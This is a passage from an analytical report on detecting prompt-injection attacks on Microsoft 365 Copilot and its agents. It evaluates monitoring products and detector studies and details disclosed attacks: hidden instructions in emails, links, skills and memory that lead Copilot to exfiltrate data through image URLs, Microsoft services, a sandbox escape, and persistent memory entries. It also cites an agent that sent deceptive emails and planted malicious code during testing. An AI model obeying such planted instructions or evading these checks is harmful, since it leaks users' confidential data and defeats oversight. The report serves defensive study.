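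Splunk's *M365 Copilot Application Usage Pattern Anomalies* flags users who sign in from more than one city, generate more than 100 events a day or use more than two Copilot apps. It doesn't compare users with their own past activity. By default, the search runs every hour on 60 minutes of records, and on this schedule the daily limit doesn't work as described. The code rounds 60 minutes to zero days, so it skips the daily average and uses the raw count. This makes the limit 100 events an hour, which a busy intruder could easily stay below.

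Splunk's *M365 Copilot Session Origin Anomalies* checks only the number of cities. Splunk warns that it may flag business travellers and people using VPNs, which can make a connection appear to come from elsewhere. Both searches are off by default. Once an administrator turns them on, a match adds a finding with a risk score of 20 instead of raising a full alert. Splunk lists only exported prompts and sign-in logs as data sources for the eight searches. None of them could detect that Priya's assistant had opened the price list, because they lack Copilot's list of opened files.

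*Suspicious Copilot for M365 Access*, by the security company Vectra AI, describes a detection that compares locations with a baseline and flags Copilot sessions from places that are unusual for the user or the company. Vectra acknowledges that remote work can trigger it and considers it most useful when other detections point to the same account. The company's *Copilot for M365 Detection and Response* advertises detection of data harvesting and jailbreaks, with a response within minutes, but gives no detection or false positive rates.

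Darktrace, which also sells behaviour analysis, launched SECURE AI in early 2026. The company says the product can analyse prompts, sessions and data access in assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise. At the launch, Darktrace reported that the uploads to AI services its software found unusual had averaged 75 MB per account over five months, which it equated to 4,700 pages. These uploads were not necessarily harmful. A designer could reach 75 MB by uploading a few large images that contain nothing confidential.

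In *When AI Agents Attack*, Stevens (2026) makes Darktrace's case for behaviour analysis using an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute was testing AI agents with internet access and recorded 19 cases of unsanctioned activity across 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent sent deceptive emails and tried to add malicious code to an unrelated software project. Stevens argues that each step used a legitimate service and that only the sequence revealed an attack. He is probably right that a list of known threats would have missed the attack. However, he describes only how Darktrace's products might have reacted. The institute's security team detected the activity with commercial monitoring software, but only after it had happened.

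### Measurements from simulated agents

No one appears to have published an independent test of behaviour analysis on an office assistant. The closest evidence comes from simulated agents, where researchers can record every tool call and know which sessions contain attacks.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven earlier evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. That is far more than most employers would expect in practice, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated how several detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions were successful attacks.

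The main test in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) used 12,536 artificial sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical settings, including failed attacks and harmless sessions that resemble attacks. One detector counted how often an agent used each tool and measured features such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs. Its AUC was 0.88. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would raise 203 alerts, only 15 of them for real attacks. A detector that also used the order of the tool calls would raise 58 alerts, 14 of them for real attacks.

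Both detectors performed poorly with unfamiliar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, the false positive rate of the detector that read the order rose from 4.5% to 74%. An employer that added several new tools to its agents could therefore get many false alarms. Training the detector with some tool names hidden kept its false positive rate at 7% or below.

The detectors had also learned to treat shorter tool replies as a sign of an attack, which is misleading because an attacker can control the length of the injected text. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened it, the detection rate fell from 77% to 3% for the first detector and from 68% to zero for the second. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still have worked on an agent. In a separate test on AgentDojo, none of the detectors they had trained on Pinjari's collection did better than guessing.

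Raising the alert threshold won't necessarily remove the false alarms. *DriftNet* (2026) reports 14 false alarms from a detector of agent attacks, and the detector had assigned 12 of them an attack probability above 99%. Some came from ordinary browsing that took the agent to websites outside the user's known domains. A purchasing agent looking for new suppliers would routinely visit such websites.

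Detection is also harder because Copilot's audit log lacks the text of interactions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors with and without access to the content of tool calls. A detector that had only the tool names, the length of the replies and a numerical code for the inputs reached an AUC of 0.64. With the text of the inputs and replies, the AUC was 0.92. These results don't apply directly to Copilot, whose log names the files it opened, but they suggest that the log alone gives a detector much less useful information.

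Even with the text, the detector caught only 37% of the attacks that changed only a tool's inputs. Changing the recipient of an email would be an attack of this kind. The sample was small, with 57 such attacks.

Abbasi and colleagues had more success with AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses no baseline. It uses a language model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request and check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo, it had an AUC of 0.93 without training on those sessions, although Meta may have refined its instructions using the same benchmark. Comparing actions with the request is the right check for Priya's case, but AlignmentCheck couldn't run on the audit log alone, which lacks her request.

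False alarms would still be a problem at a 2% attack rate. With an open Llama model, AlignmentCheck's precision on AgentDojo would be about 10%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would be 32% on AgentDojo but only 5% on Pinjari's collection.

### What a fair test on an office assistant would need

A fair test would use several months of real activity from several companies, including quarter ends, business trips and employees changing jobs, which all produce harmless anomalies. Testers would let each product learn from the earlier months, then lock its thresholds before the test began. They should also introduce new agents and tools during the test, because the simulated detectors did badly with unfamiliar ones.

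The testers would have to stage attacks to measure the detection rate. They would need separate results for stolen accounts, misbehaving employees and assistants steered by prompt injection, because a product that caught every stolen account could still miss every injection. They should count only the injections that changed what the assistant did. A hundred staged attacks of each kind would give a useful but rough estimate. If a product caught 80 of one kind, its true detection rate for that kind would probably lie between 71% and 87%.

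The results should include the number of false alarms a day and the time from each attack to its alert. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend stating what share of sessions are attacks and what the harmless sessions contain. In their test, precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 4% to 12% depending only on how closely the harmless sessions resembled attacks. Testers could include Microsoft's limit of 50 events to see whether a more expensive product does any better. Testers would probably have to run the products inside each company, since the records contain sensitive information about employees.

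An employer can try a smaller version with a test account. A tester could log in from an unfamiliar location, then open an unusual number of harmless files from the normal location, and finally ask the assistant to summarize a test document containing a harmless hidden instruction. The security team would record which of the three actions raised an alert and how long it took. The trial can show that a product misses one of these actions entirely, but it can't measure a detection rate.

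## Disclosed attacks on assistants and what they show about monitoring

Security researchers have also attacked the real Copilot. They usually report a flaw to Microsoft privately and publish an account once Microsoft has fixed it. Each account covers a single attack, but in enough detail to trace where the untrusted text entered, which controls failed, how the data left and what the employee had to do. Readers can then use Microsoft's documentation of its logs to work out what a monitor would probably have recorded.

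Two terms recur in these accounts. A zero-click attack needs no mistake from the victim, who only has to use the assistant as usual. A CVSS score rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10.

### EchoLeak: theft by email

The best-known case is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Its researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot functions, according to Fortune (2025). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack that ran roughly as follows:

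1. An outsider sent an employee an email. Any sender's address would do.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material.
3. Copilot's XPIA classifier let the email through, because its instructions read like a request to the employee.
4. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive information from the conversation into the address of an outside image. Copilot had a filter for outside links, but the filter didn't recognise this kind.
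5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Copilot's web page allows images only from approved sites, and the attacker's site was not one of them. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The service contacted the attacker's server and delivered the information.

Copilot normally lists its sources, but the instructions also made it leave the email off the list. Reddy and Gujral point out that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

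If the intruder had used this attack on Priya, her audit record would presumably have listed the email as read, with no injection flag. A network gateway that recorded only site names would have logged the image request as an ordinary connection to Teams. A gateway that decrypted the traffic and kept full URLs could have found the attacker's address and the stolen prices in the request's URL.

Ravia concedes that such an email is hard to tell apart from ordinary instructions to a colleague. He suggests that monitors look for what he calls an LLM scope violation, in which text from outside the company makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. Such a monitor could raise false alarms. If Priya had asked Copilot to answer a supplier's emailed question about an invoice, she would want it to look up internal records.

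According to Ravia, no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. The DLP rule that keeps external email out of Copilot would now block this route, but Microsoft released it only in July 2026.

### Microsoft's own services as the way out

A year after EchoLeak, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that got data out through Bing. The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a prompt. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot's enterprise search ran the prompt as if the employee had typed it. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. The subject line alone may be enough for an attacker, since some services put security codes there.

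Copilot had a safeguard that turned web code in an answer into plain text, which would have stopped the browser from loading the image. But the safeguard ran only once the answer was complete, while the browser displayed the answer as it arrived. By the time the safeguard ran, the browser had requested the image from Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing had fetched it from the attacker's server.

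A filter that judges links by their domain would have allowed this link, because it led to a Microsoft domain. Copilot's XPIA classifiers check retrieved material, but these instructions arrived in place of the employee's own prompt. If Copilot stored that prompt as it stores others, an investigator could have found the attacker's instructions in the employee's mailbox, but they would have looked as if the employee had typed them.

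Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot links that contain web code or instructions about images. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* lists unusual requests to Bing's image service as another sign to look for. Varonis also advises reviewing the list of approved sites, but Microsoft owns Copilot's list, so customers can't remove Bing from it.

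Published severity scores for SearchLeak range from 6.5 to 10. Microsoft called the flaw critical on its own scale but gave it a medium CVSS score of 6.5 because the victim had to click a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, judging that the attack needed no user action. The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the database, so the database may have changed its entry. Kiteworks' *SearchLeak*, a post by a security vendor, attributes a score of 9.1 to Microsoft, and TechRadar reported "10/10 critical". Neither figure matches Microsoft's record. The score made little practical difference to customers because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so they had nothing to install.

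Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June 2026, and within about two months researchers reported another attack that used Bing. Simonovich (2026) disclosed it in *ReLeak* on December 3, along with two other zero-click attacks. The same team had found EchoLeak. It joined the network security company Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this time the team had AI agents write and test the malicious prompts.

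All three ReLeak attacks started with an email that passed Copilot's XPIA protections. In the one that used Bing, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, much as in SearchLeak, but the employee didn't have to click anything.

In another attack, Copilot created a file containing a link with the data in its address. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved the file to the company's storage, where Microsoft's background processes followed the link, which sent the data to the attacker. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the chat had ended.

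Microsoft's servers made that request, so the company's own gateway had nothing to inspect. But the file would have stayed in storage, and Copilot's audit records can list files it creates. A scan of new files for links to unknown sites might have found the attack afterwards.

These attacks exploit the same two weaknesses. The injection detector doesn't stop the instructions, and then a trusted Microsoft service sends the data out. The list of approved sites limits which sites the browser may contact, but not which sites Teams or Bing contacts next. Web developers have known for more than a decade that attackers can misuse a server this way. Now an email or a link can also make an assistant gather the data and build the address.

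Other assistants have had flaws like Copilot's. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The Hacker News reports that a flaw known as GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, let attackers obtain company data by hiding instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email. The same article describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that sent data out one character at a time by choosing among addresses the attacker had prepared. A monitor that checked each address for a password or a price would have missed it.

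### Agents that send messages and run code

An agent gives an attacker more ways to send data out. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, describes an attack on a preview version of Cowork that used a skill, a file an employee uploads to give Cowork instructions for a task. In the test, the employee had found the skill online, and five of its 81 lines were malicious.

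When the employee asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork followed those five lines. It collected download links for the employee's files and put them in a Teams message addressed to the employee. Anyone with one of these links could download the file without signing in. The message also contained outside images whose addresses included the links, so opening the message sent the links to the attacker.

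PromptArmor found that Cowork skipped its usual request for approval when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. A monitor that checked only for approved recipients would also have allowed the message, because the user was inside the company. To catch the attack, it would have had to check the message body for images hosted outside the company.

Cowork's activity view listed its actions but never showed the content of the Teams message, even when the user clicked on that action. A careful employee who saw that Cowork had sent a message and opened Teams to read it would have completed the attack. If the employee's device loaded the images itself, a network gateway might have logged a request to an unknown site.

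The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Five trials are too few for a precise rate, since an attack that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in twenty. PromptArmor writes that a web page or a connected tool could carry the injection instead, but we can't infer the success rate for an email from trials with a skill. Employees upload skills for the assistant to follow, so instructions in a skill look more legitimate than instructions in an email.

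Using a stronger model did not prevent the attack. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7 directly, the same injection worked, and Cowork leaked more documents because the model searched more thoroughly.

Administrators can limit the damage by blocking downloads from particular sites or of files with a certain sensitivity label. But employees then can't print those files or open them in Word or Excel, so few companies would do this for everyday documents. The risk is greater if the task is scheduled, as a weekly recap easily could be, because the injection would then run every week with nobody watching.

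PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, published in September 2026, describes an attack using code that Cowork runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have no access to untrusted sites. The employee again used a skill found online, this time to compare two documents. The skill's script produced a genuine comparison but also got around the network block and fetched commands from the attacker's server. The attacker could then read email, files, chat history and data from connected plugins.

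A prompt injection detector might have missed this attack because the harmful part was program code. The employee could not end the attack by pressing the stop button, because programs already running in the background kept running. An alert would have helped only if the security team had another way to shut down the sandbox.

The remaining ReLeak attack exploited a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot runs code in a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocks outgoing traffic, but Cato's researchers found ways to send data from the sandbox directly to an outside server, without using Teams or Bing. Because the connection started on Microsoft's servers, probably only Microsoft could have recorded it.

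### Instructions that outlast the conversation

In 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot a memory, on by default, that stores facts and preferences for use in later conversations. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how he used this memory to make an attack permanent.

The employee uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Copilot end the summary with a harmless question. When the employee answered, Copilot saved an instruction from the attacker to its memory. In a later conversation, the employee pasted in a password. Copilot followed the stored instruction and displayed a small web page. When the browser loaded an outside file for that page, it sent the password to Rehberger's server.

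Copilot's page preview removed images but not every kind of content that a browser loads from external servers. Rehberger also found that the list of approved sites differed between Word, Excel, SharePoint and the other programs that contain Copilot, so an employer that tested the attack in one program could not assume the same result in another.

The only visible sign of the saved instruction was a small "Memory updated" notice under the employee's message. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory left no entries in the audit log. The record of the later conversation would not have listed the malicious document either, because the attack no longer depended on it. To find the instruction, an investigator would have had to look in the memory itself.

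Ordinary files can have a similar effect. In the attack on Word that halved the figures in a report, Copilot also copied the hidden instructions into the finished report. When the researcher, Håkon Måløy, used that report as the source for another draft, Copilot halved the figures again, although the original file was gone. The instructions were now in an internal document, which a rule against external content would not have excluded. The Hacker News notes that the attack couldn't spread by itself, because an employee had to use an infected file in each new draft.

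Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, shows why a monitor that inspects only the first prompt is not enough. One click on a link started a conversation, and Copilot then received further instructions from the attacker's server. The safeguards against data leaks applied only to the first request, and the first prompt didn't reveal what the attacker would ask for next. The data theft could continue after the victim had closed the chat.

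In one part of CoSnitch, the victim gave Copilot a harmless prompt to summarize a web page, and hidden text on the page added instructions to Copilot's memory. Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026) reports that the stored instructions survived a password change, a normal response to a break-in, and that the victim could remove them only by checking the memory settings by hand.

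### The cases compared

The table covers the attacks on Microsoft's workplace products. The entries in the traces column are inferences from how each attack worked. Repair times for the three ReLeak flaws are ranges because the accounts give only the period in which Cato reported the flaws.

| Attack | Entry | What the employee did | Exit | Where to look for a trace | Report to fix | CVSS score |
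|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image request through Teams | Full address of the image request | About 4 months | 9.3 |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot | Clicked the link | Image request through Bing | Stored prompt; full address of the image request | Report date not published | Microsoft 6.5; others 7.5, 9.1 and 10 |
| Cowork, message | Skill | Uploaded the skill, asked for a recap, opened the message | Images in a Teams message | The message in Teams | No fix reported | None reported |
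| Cowork, sandbox | Script in a skill | Uploaded the skill, asked for a comparison | Direct connection from the sandbox | The skill's files | 56 days | None reported |
| ReLeak, image | Email | Used Copilot as usual | Image request through Bing | Full address of the image request | 87 to 109 days | Not yet published |
| ReLeak, file | Email | Used Copilot as usual | Microsoft's background processes | Links in the new file | 83 to 105 days | Not yet published |
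| ReLeak, code | Email | Used Copilot as usual | Direct connection from the sandbox | Probably only Microsoft's own records | 28 to 50 days | 8.6 |
| Copirate 365 | Document | Asked for a summary, answered a question | Outside file loaded by a page preview | Copilot's memory | 140 days | None reported |

These attacks left traces in several places, mostly outside the Copilot audit log, so a product that reads only that log would have had little chance of detecting them.

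### How Microsoft repaired the flaws

Microsoft began repairing EchoLeak by April 2025, finished in May and published an advisory on June 11. The Hacker News (2025) reported that customers didn't need to do anything, but they didn't learn of the flaw until after it was fixed. The consumer product had some of the longest waits for fixes. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Fixing CoSnitch took from December 2025 to August 18, 2026, although Microsoft added some protection in February.

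Slow repairs also make it harder to search for past attacks. On the day Microsoft published its EchoLeak advisory, audit logs kept for the default 180 days went back only to mid-December 2024, a few weeks before Aim reported the flaw in January. If anyone had exploited the flaw in the autumn of 2024, those records would already have been gone.

Some fixes stop one attack without removing the underlying weakness. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft confirmed Måløy's findings about Word. It first blocked the wording of his hidden text, then moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy changed the instructions, and the full attack worked on GPT-5.6 the next day. It still worked in some form when he published on July 28, 144 days after his report. The Hacker News found no CVE number or separate advisory for it.

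Måløy argues that blocking individual texts can't solve the problem, because a model has to read the attacker's text to judge it. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." His argument applies to a language model used as a judge, but not to ordinary code that blocks certain actions. Microsoft similarly wrote in a June 2026 post about AI memory that prompting alone "is not a reliable security boundary" and that fixed software controls should govern access to memory.

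Microsoft paid Rehberger a bounty for his findings. It fixed the memory attack by December 6, 2025, less than two months after his first report, but took until March 5, 2026 to close the route for sending data out. He thinks Microsoft probably fixed the memory attack by training the model further and blocking more suspicious text, defenses that a new wording might get past.

To stop stolen data from leaving, Rehberger recommends a check that he says Google and OpenAI already use. Their assistants can open an address without the user's approval only if their search engine's index already lists it as a public page. An address that an assistant has just built from stolen data would not be in the index. Rehberger doesn't believe Copilot had this check when he wrote, and he warns that an attacker could still leak small amounts of data despite it. However, the check would cover addresses the assistant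 has never encountered, whereas fixing one Bing or Teams service doesn't fix the others.

### What a disclosure can prove

A working attack proves that data could leave the company on the day of the test. Microsoft's fixes and CVE records support the researchers' accounts of EchoLeak, SearchLeak, Copirate 365 and the ReLeak attack that ran code. The evidence for the Cowork message attack is PromptArmor's own demonstration. PromptArmor described it as a product design risk rather than a specific bug, and reported no fix.

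Disclosures don't show how often criminals use such paths. Researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom count the attempts that fail, so there is no total for calculating a rate. The number of disclosures also depends on how many people are looking for flaws and how skilled they are. Cato's team found one major flaw in 2025 and three in 2026, but by then it had AI agents to help, so the increase doesn't prove that Copilot became less secure.

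Demonstrations can also appear in incident statistics as real thefts. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes SearchLeak as directly causing harm, although Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use. Anyone counting AI incidents from such entries would need to check whether each one had a victim.

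Many of the companies that disclose these attacks sell protection against them. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending guardrails that Aim built from its findings, but gives no detection or false positive rate for them. Cato sells AI security products, Varonis invites readers of its SearchLeak report to book a demonstration, and PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI in other suppliers' products. Their technical findings can still be sound, and Microsoft confirmed several by fixing the flaws. The commercial interest matters more when a company describes how hard an attack was to notice or what would have stopped it.

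In the CoSnitch attack, the link that the victim clicked contained the malicious prompt, so a company that inspected full web addresses would have had a signal to look for. Varonis recommends searching for such links to detect SearchLeak, a similar attack. However, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* (Blake, 2026) reports that Varonis summed up CoSnitch as "three vulnerabilities, one click, and zero anomalous signals."

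An employer can ask a monitoring provider which record would have revealed a published attack, whether its product collects that record, and whether the product could have acted before the data left. For the ReLeak attack that used a file, a provider might answer that its product checks the links in new documents. The employer can test this by having Copilot create a document with a link to a harmless site that the employer controls. If the site receives a visit and the product raises no alert, the provider's answer was wrong.

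## What has been observed in real use and what surveys report

Several companies and a team of independent and university researchers have searched real email and public web pages for injected text to find out how often people attempt prompt injection outside the laboratory. They found many attempts, but most were pranks, advertising or efforts by website owners to keep AI programs away. There is much less evidence of a workplace assistant following an attacker's instructions outside a test.

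### Injected text in email

Microsoft's email filter caught almost 10,000 prompt injections in four weeks, by the company's count in November 2026. The company detected far more ordinary phishing, about 7.6 billion emails between April and June (Microsoft, 2026), or some 2.3 billion every four weeks. If phishing continued at that rate into the autumn, Microsoft detected roughly one injection for every 230,000 phishing emails.

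The true number of injections is probably higher, since the filter covers only customers with certain licences and must miss some attacks. The total doesn't show how many attackers there were, because one person could have sent thousands of the emails. The filter also quarantines what it catches, so the count can't show whether an assistant would have followed the injected instructions.

Counting injections by their appearance can be very inaccurate. Microsoft (2026) reported in September that its researchers had searched email for a type of invisible character that can hide instructions from people while leaving them readable to a model. The first version of the search matched harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, the search matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026,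 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

The researchers sampled the flagged messages and found no instructions to an assistant. About 96% of the matches came from a phishing campaign offering business loans, which had put the invisible characters inside words like "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them. Without this check, the daily totals would have looked like a huge number of prompt injection attempts.

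Mail security firms also define prompt injection in different ways. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, use the term for hidden text that misleads an AI filter, even if the text contains no instruction. One of their examples is a phishing email with a real Adidas newsletter hidden in it, and another contains a passage from a romance novel. The attackers hoped the filter would mistake the emails for ordinary newsletters. Neither email would count as a prompt injection under the definition used for Priya's case.

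Bertiger and Wescott describe attacks on agents that manage mailboxes as "mostly proof of concept". They estimate that the kind of injection that makes headlines is under 1% of what they see, though it is unclear whether that is a share of injections, malicious emails or all emails. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026), Scholten and Filar reported that attempts to fool AI security tools made up almost all the injections Sublime was finding. So emails that target an AI system are usually aimed at the filter, not the employee's assistant.

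Some attempts to manipulate assistants come from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written to influence an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. Many of the prompts were behind buttons offering to summarize an article. When someone clicked, the link opened an assistant with a prompt that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source.

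Microsoft counted distinct prompts rather than emails or clicks, so a prompt sent to a million people counts once. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours that people had reported in Copilot. But the risk is plausible for a buyer like Priya. If she clicked such a button on a valve maker's blog, her assistant might favour that company months later when she asked it to compare suppliers.

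### Injected text on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) gives the most detailed count of prompt injections on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and found 27,860 matches. They then checked each match and found that 12,075, on 9,676 pages, were real instructions to an AI system rather than, for example, part of a tutorial about prompt injection.

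That is about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites), so a few site owners account for most of the total. Site owners had placed about 81% of the injections themselves, and fewer than 2% came from visitors' comments. Khodayari and colleagues found copies of some of the pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those pages already contained an injection then.

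Adding two more search services brought the collection to 15,387 injections. About 4,000 of these were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to expose AI bots, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template instructed the AI to return random numbers. An assistant that followed it would produce a useless summary but wouldn't leak anything.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would follow injected instructions by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. They gave each model four versions of every page, from plain text to the full web server response. Small models followed the injections 8% of the time when given plain text. Commercial models did so in 5 of 800 attempts (0.6%) across all versions. In six cases, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

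These are laboratory results for models that could only write a summary. They don't show how often a real assistant, with its own safeguards and tools, has followed the instructions in one of these pages. Some of the low rates are misleading because the longer versions of a page were often too long for a model to process, so it failed before producing a summary.

Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, and reported in April 2026 that the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used the Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. They found a few attempts to steal data, but these were crude, and the example they published was a website owner's experiment. They did not find significant use of the advanced methods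 that security researchers published in 2025.

Google's increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, which it did not give. A rise from 50 cases to 66 could easily be chance, while a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 almost certainly would not be. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of Forcepoint, another security company. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint's researchers found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. They may be right, but the shared wording could also come from website owners copying each other, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95% of their cases, most of which weren't thefts.

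*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, is more alarming. It argues that attackers are using web-based injection, and reports attempts to delete databases, make payments and obtain company contacts. Its best example is a scam advertisement, found in December 2025, with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real ad-checking system.

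Unit 42 sorted its detections by what the attacker wanted. In the largest group, 28.6% of detections, the attacker tried to make an AI produce irrelevant output. Data destruction was next at 14.2%. Unit 42 also rates severity by intent rather than by how likely an attack is to work, because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed. For example, it gives a line in the footer of a personal website its highest rating, "critical", because the line is meant to obtain a company's contact details.

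None of the three web studies covers files in a company's own storage, and Common Crawl, which two of them used, leaves out most pages that require a login. These gaps matter more for offices than for the web. The two Common Crawl studies also searched for known phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that in the ReLeak attacks, Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. A phrase search would probably have missed the second instruction.

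| Source | Sample and period | What counted | Did an assistant obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, email filter | Customers' email, four weeks in autumn 2026 | Attempts to extract information, discover tools or expose system prompts | Unknown, because the filter quarantined the emails |
| Microsoft, invisible characters | Email, February to June 2026 | A type of character that can hide instructions | The sampled messages contained no instructions |
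| Microsoft, promotional links | AI-related links in email, 60 days, published February 2026 | Prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory | Varied by assistant; no count of people affected |
| Bertiger and Wescott | Email that Sublime analyses, spring 2026 | Any added text meant to mislead an AI system | Sublime's own AI tools caught both examples |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, October 2025 | Known phrases that functioned as instructions to an AI | In a laboratory test, up to 8% of the time |
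| Google | 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, November 2025 to February 2026 | Known phrases, sorted by intent | No test reported |
| Unit 42 | Web traffic and pages that Palo Alto Networks monitors, published March 2026 | Instructions to an AI in web content, sorted by intent | No confirmed success in the advertising case |

### Whether anyone exploited the Copilot flaws

Microsoft and the researchers who found the main Copilot flaws have reported no criminal use of them, but their statements differ in strength. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and told Fortune that its customers were unaffected. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national response team, says only that there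 were no reports of active exploitation of SearchLeak. TechRadar reports that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks using ReLeak.

Microsoft is in the best position to check because, once it knows how an attack works, it can search its server records for the same pattern, such as image requests that carried data to an unknown address. It can only search records it kept, and it may miss an attacker who used a different route. An employer would want to know which records Microsoft searched and how far back they went.

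Researchers can check much less. Cato's team could examine its own tests and perhaps its customers' network traffic, but not other companies' Copilot conversations. Customers can search their own logs, but these have had gaps and may no longer cover the period before a fix. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that prompt abuse may leave "little or no obvious trace" and can go unnoticed without proper logging.

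A lack of reports is still some evidence, and how much depends on how likely a victim is to notice. If each of n victims independently has a probability p of discovering the theft and reporting it, the chance that nobody reports anything is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose there were 50 victims. If each had a 10% chance of noticing and reporting the attack, the chance of no reports at all would be 0.5%. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of no reports would be about 61%. The absence of reports is therefore a good reason to doubt that criminals used these flaws for large-scale extortion, where victims find out because the criminals tell them, but it gives little reason to rule out a few quiet thefts by spies or competitors.

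Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reports only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection in general so far. Darktrace sells protection against these attacks and would benefit from a higher number, which makes the low figure more believable. But the figure covers only documented victims, so it also misses attacks that went unnoticed.

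Criminals have also stolen data from AI users without manipulating a model. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) summarizes Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. In December 2025, Microsoft found a malicious browser extension that was collecting people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek by reading them in the browser. It had more than 600,000 installations and affected almost 10,000 organisations.

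In another confirmed case, from August 2025, malware called s1ngularity looked for AI coding assistants on infected computers and ran them to search for passwords and keys. It leaked about 20,000 files from 225 victims. Because the malware was already running on the victims' machines, the case doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same by sending an email.

Ordinary break-ins also remain common. Attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the intrusions Microsoft's incident responders investigated that year, up from 7% the year before. An intruder with Priya's stolen password can ask her assistant for the supplier prices without hiding instructions anywhere.

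### Uploads and unapproved AI services

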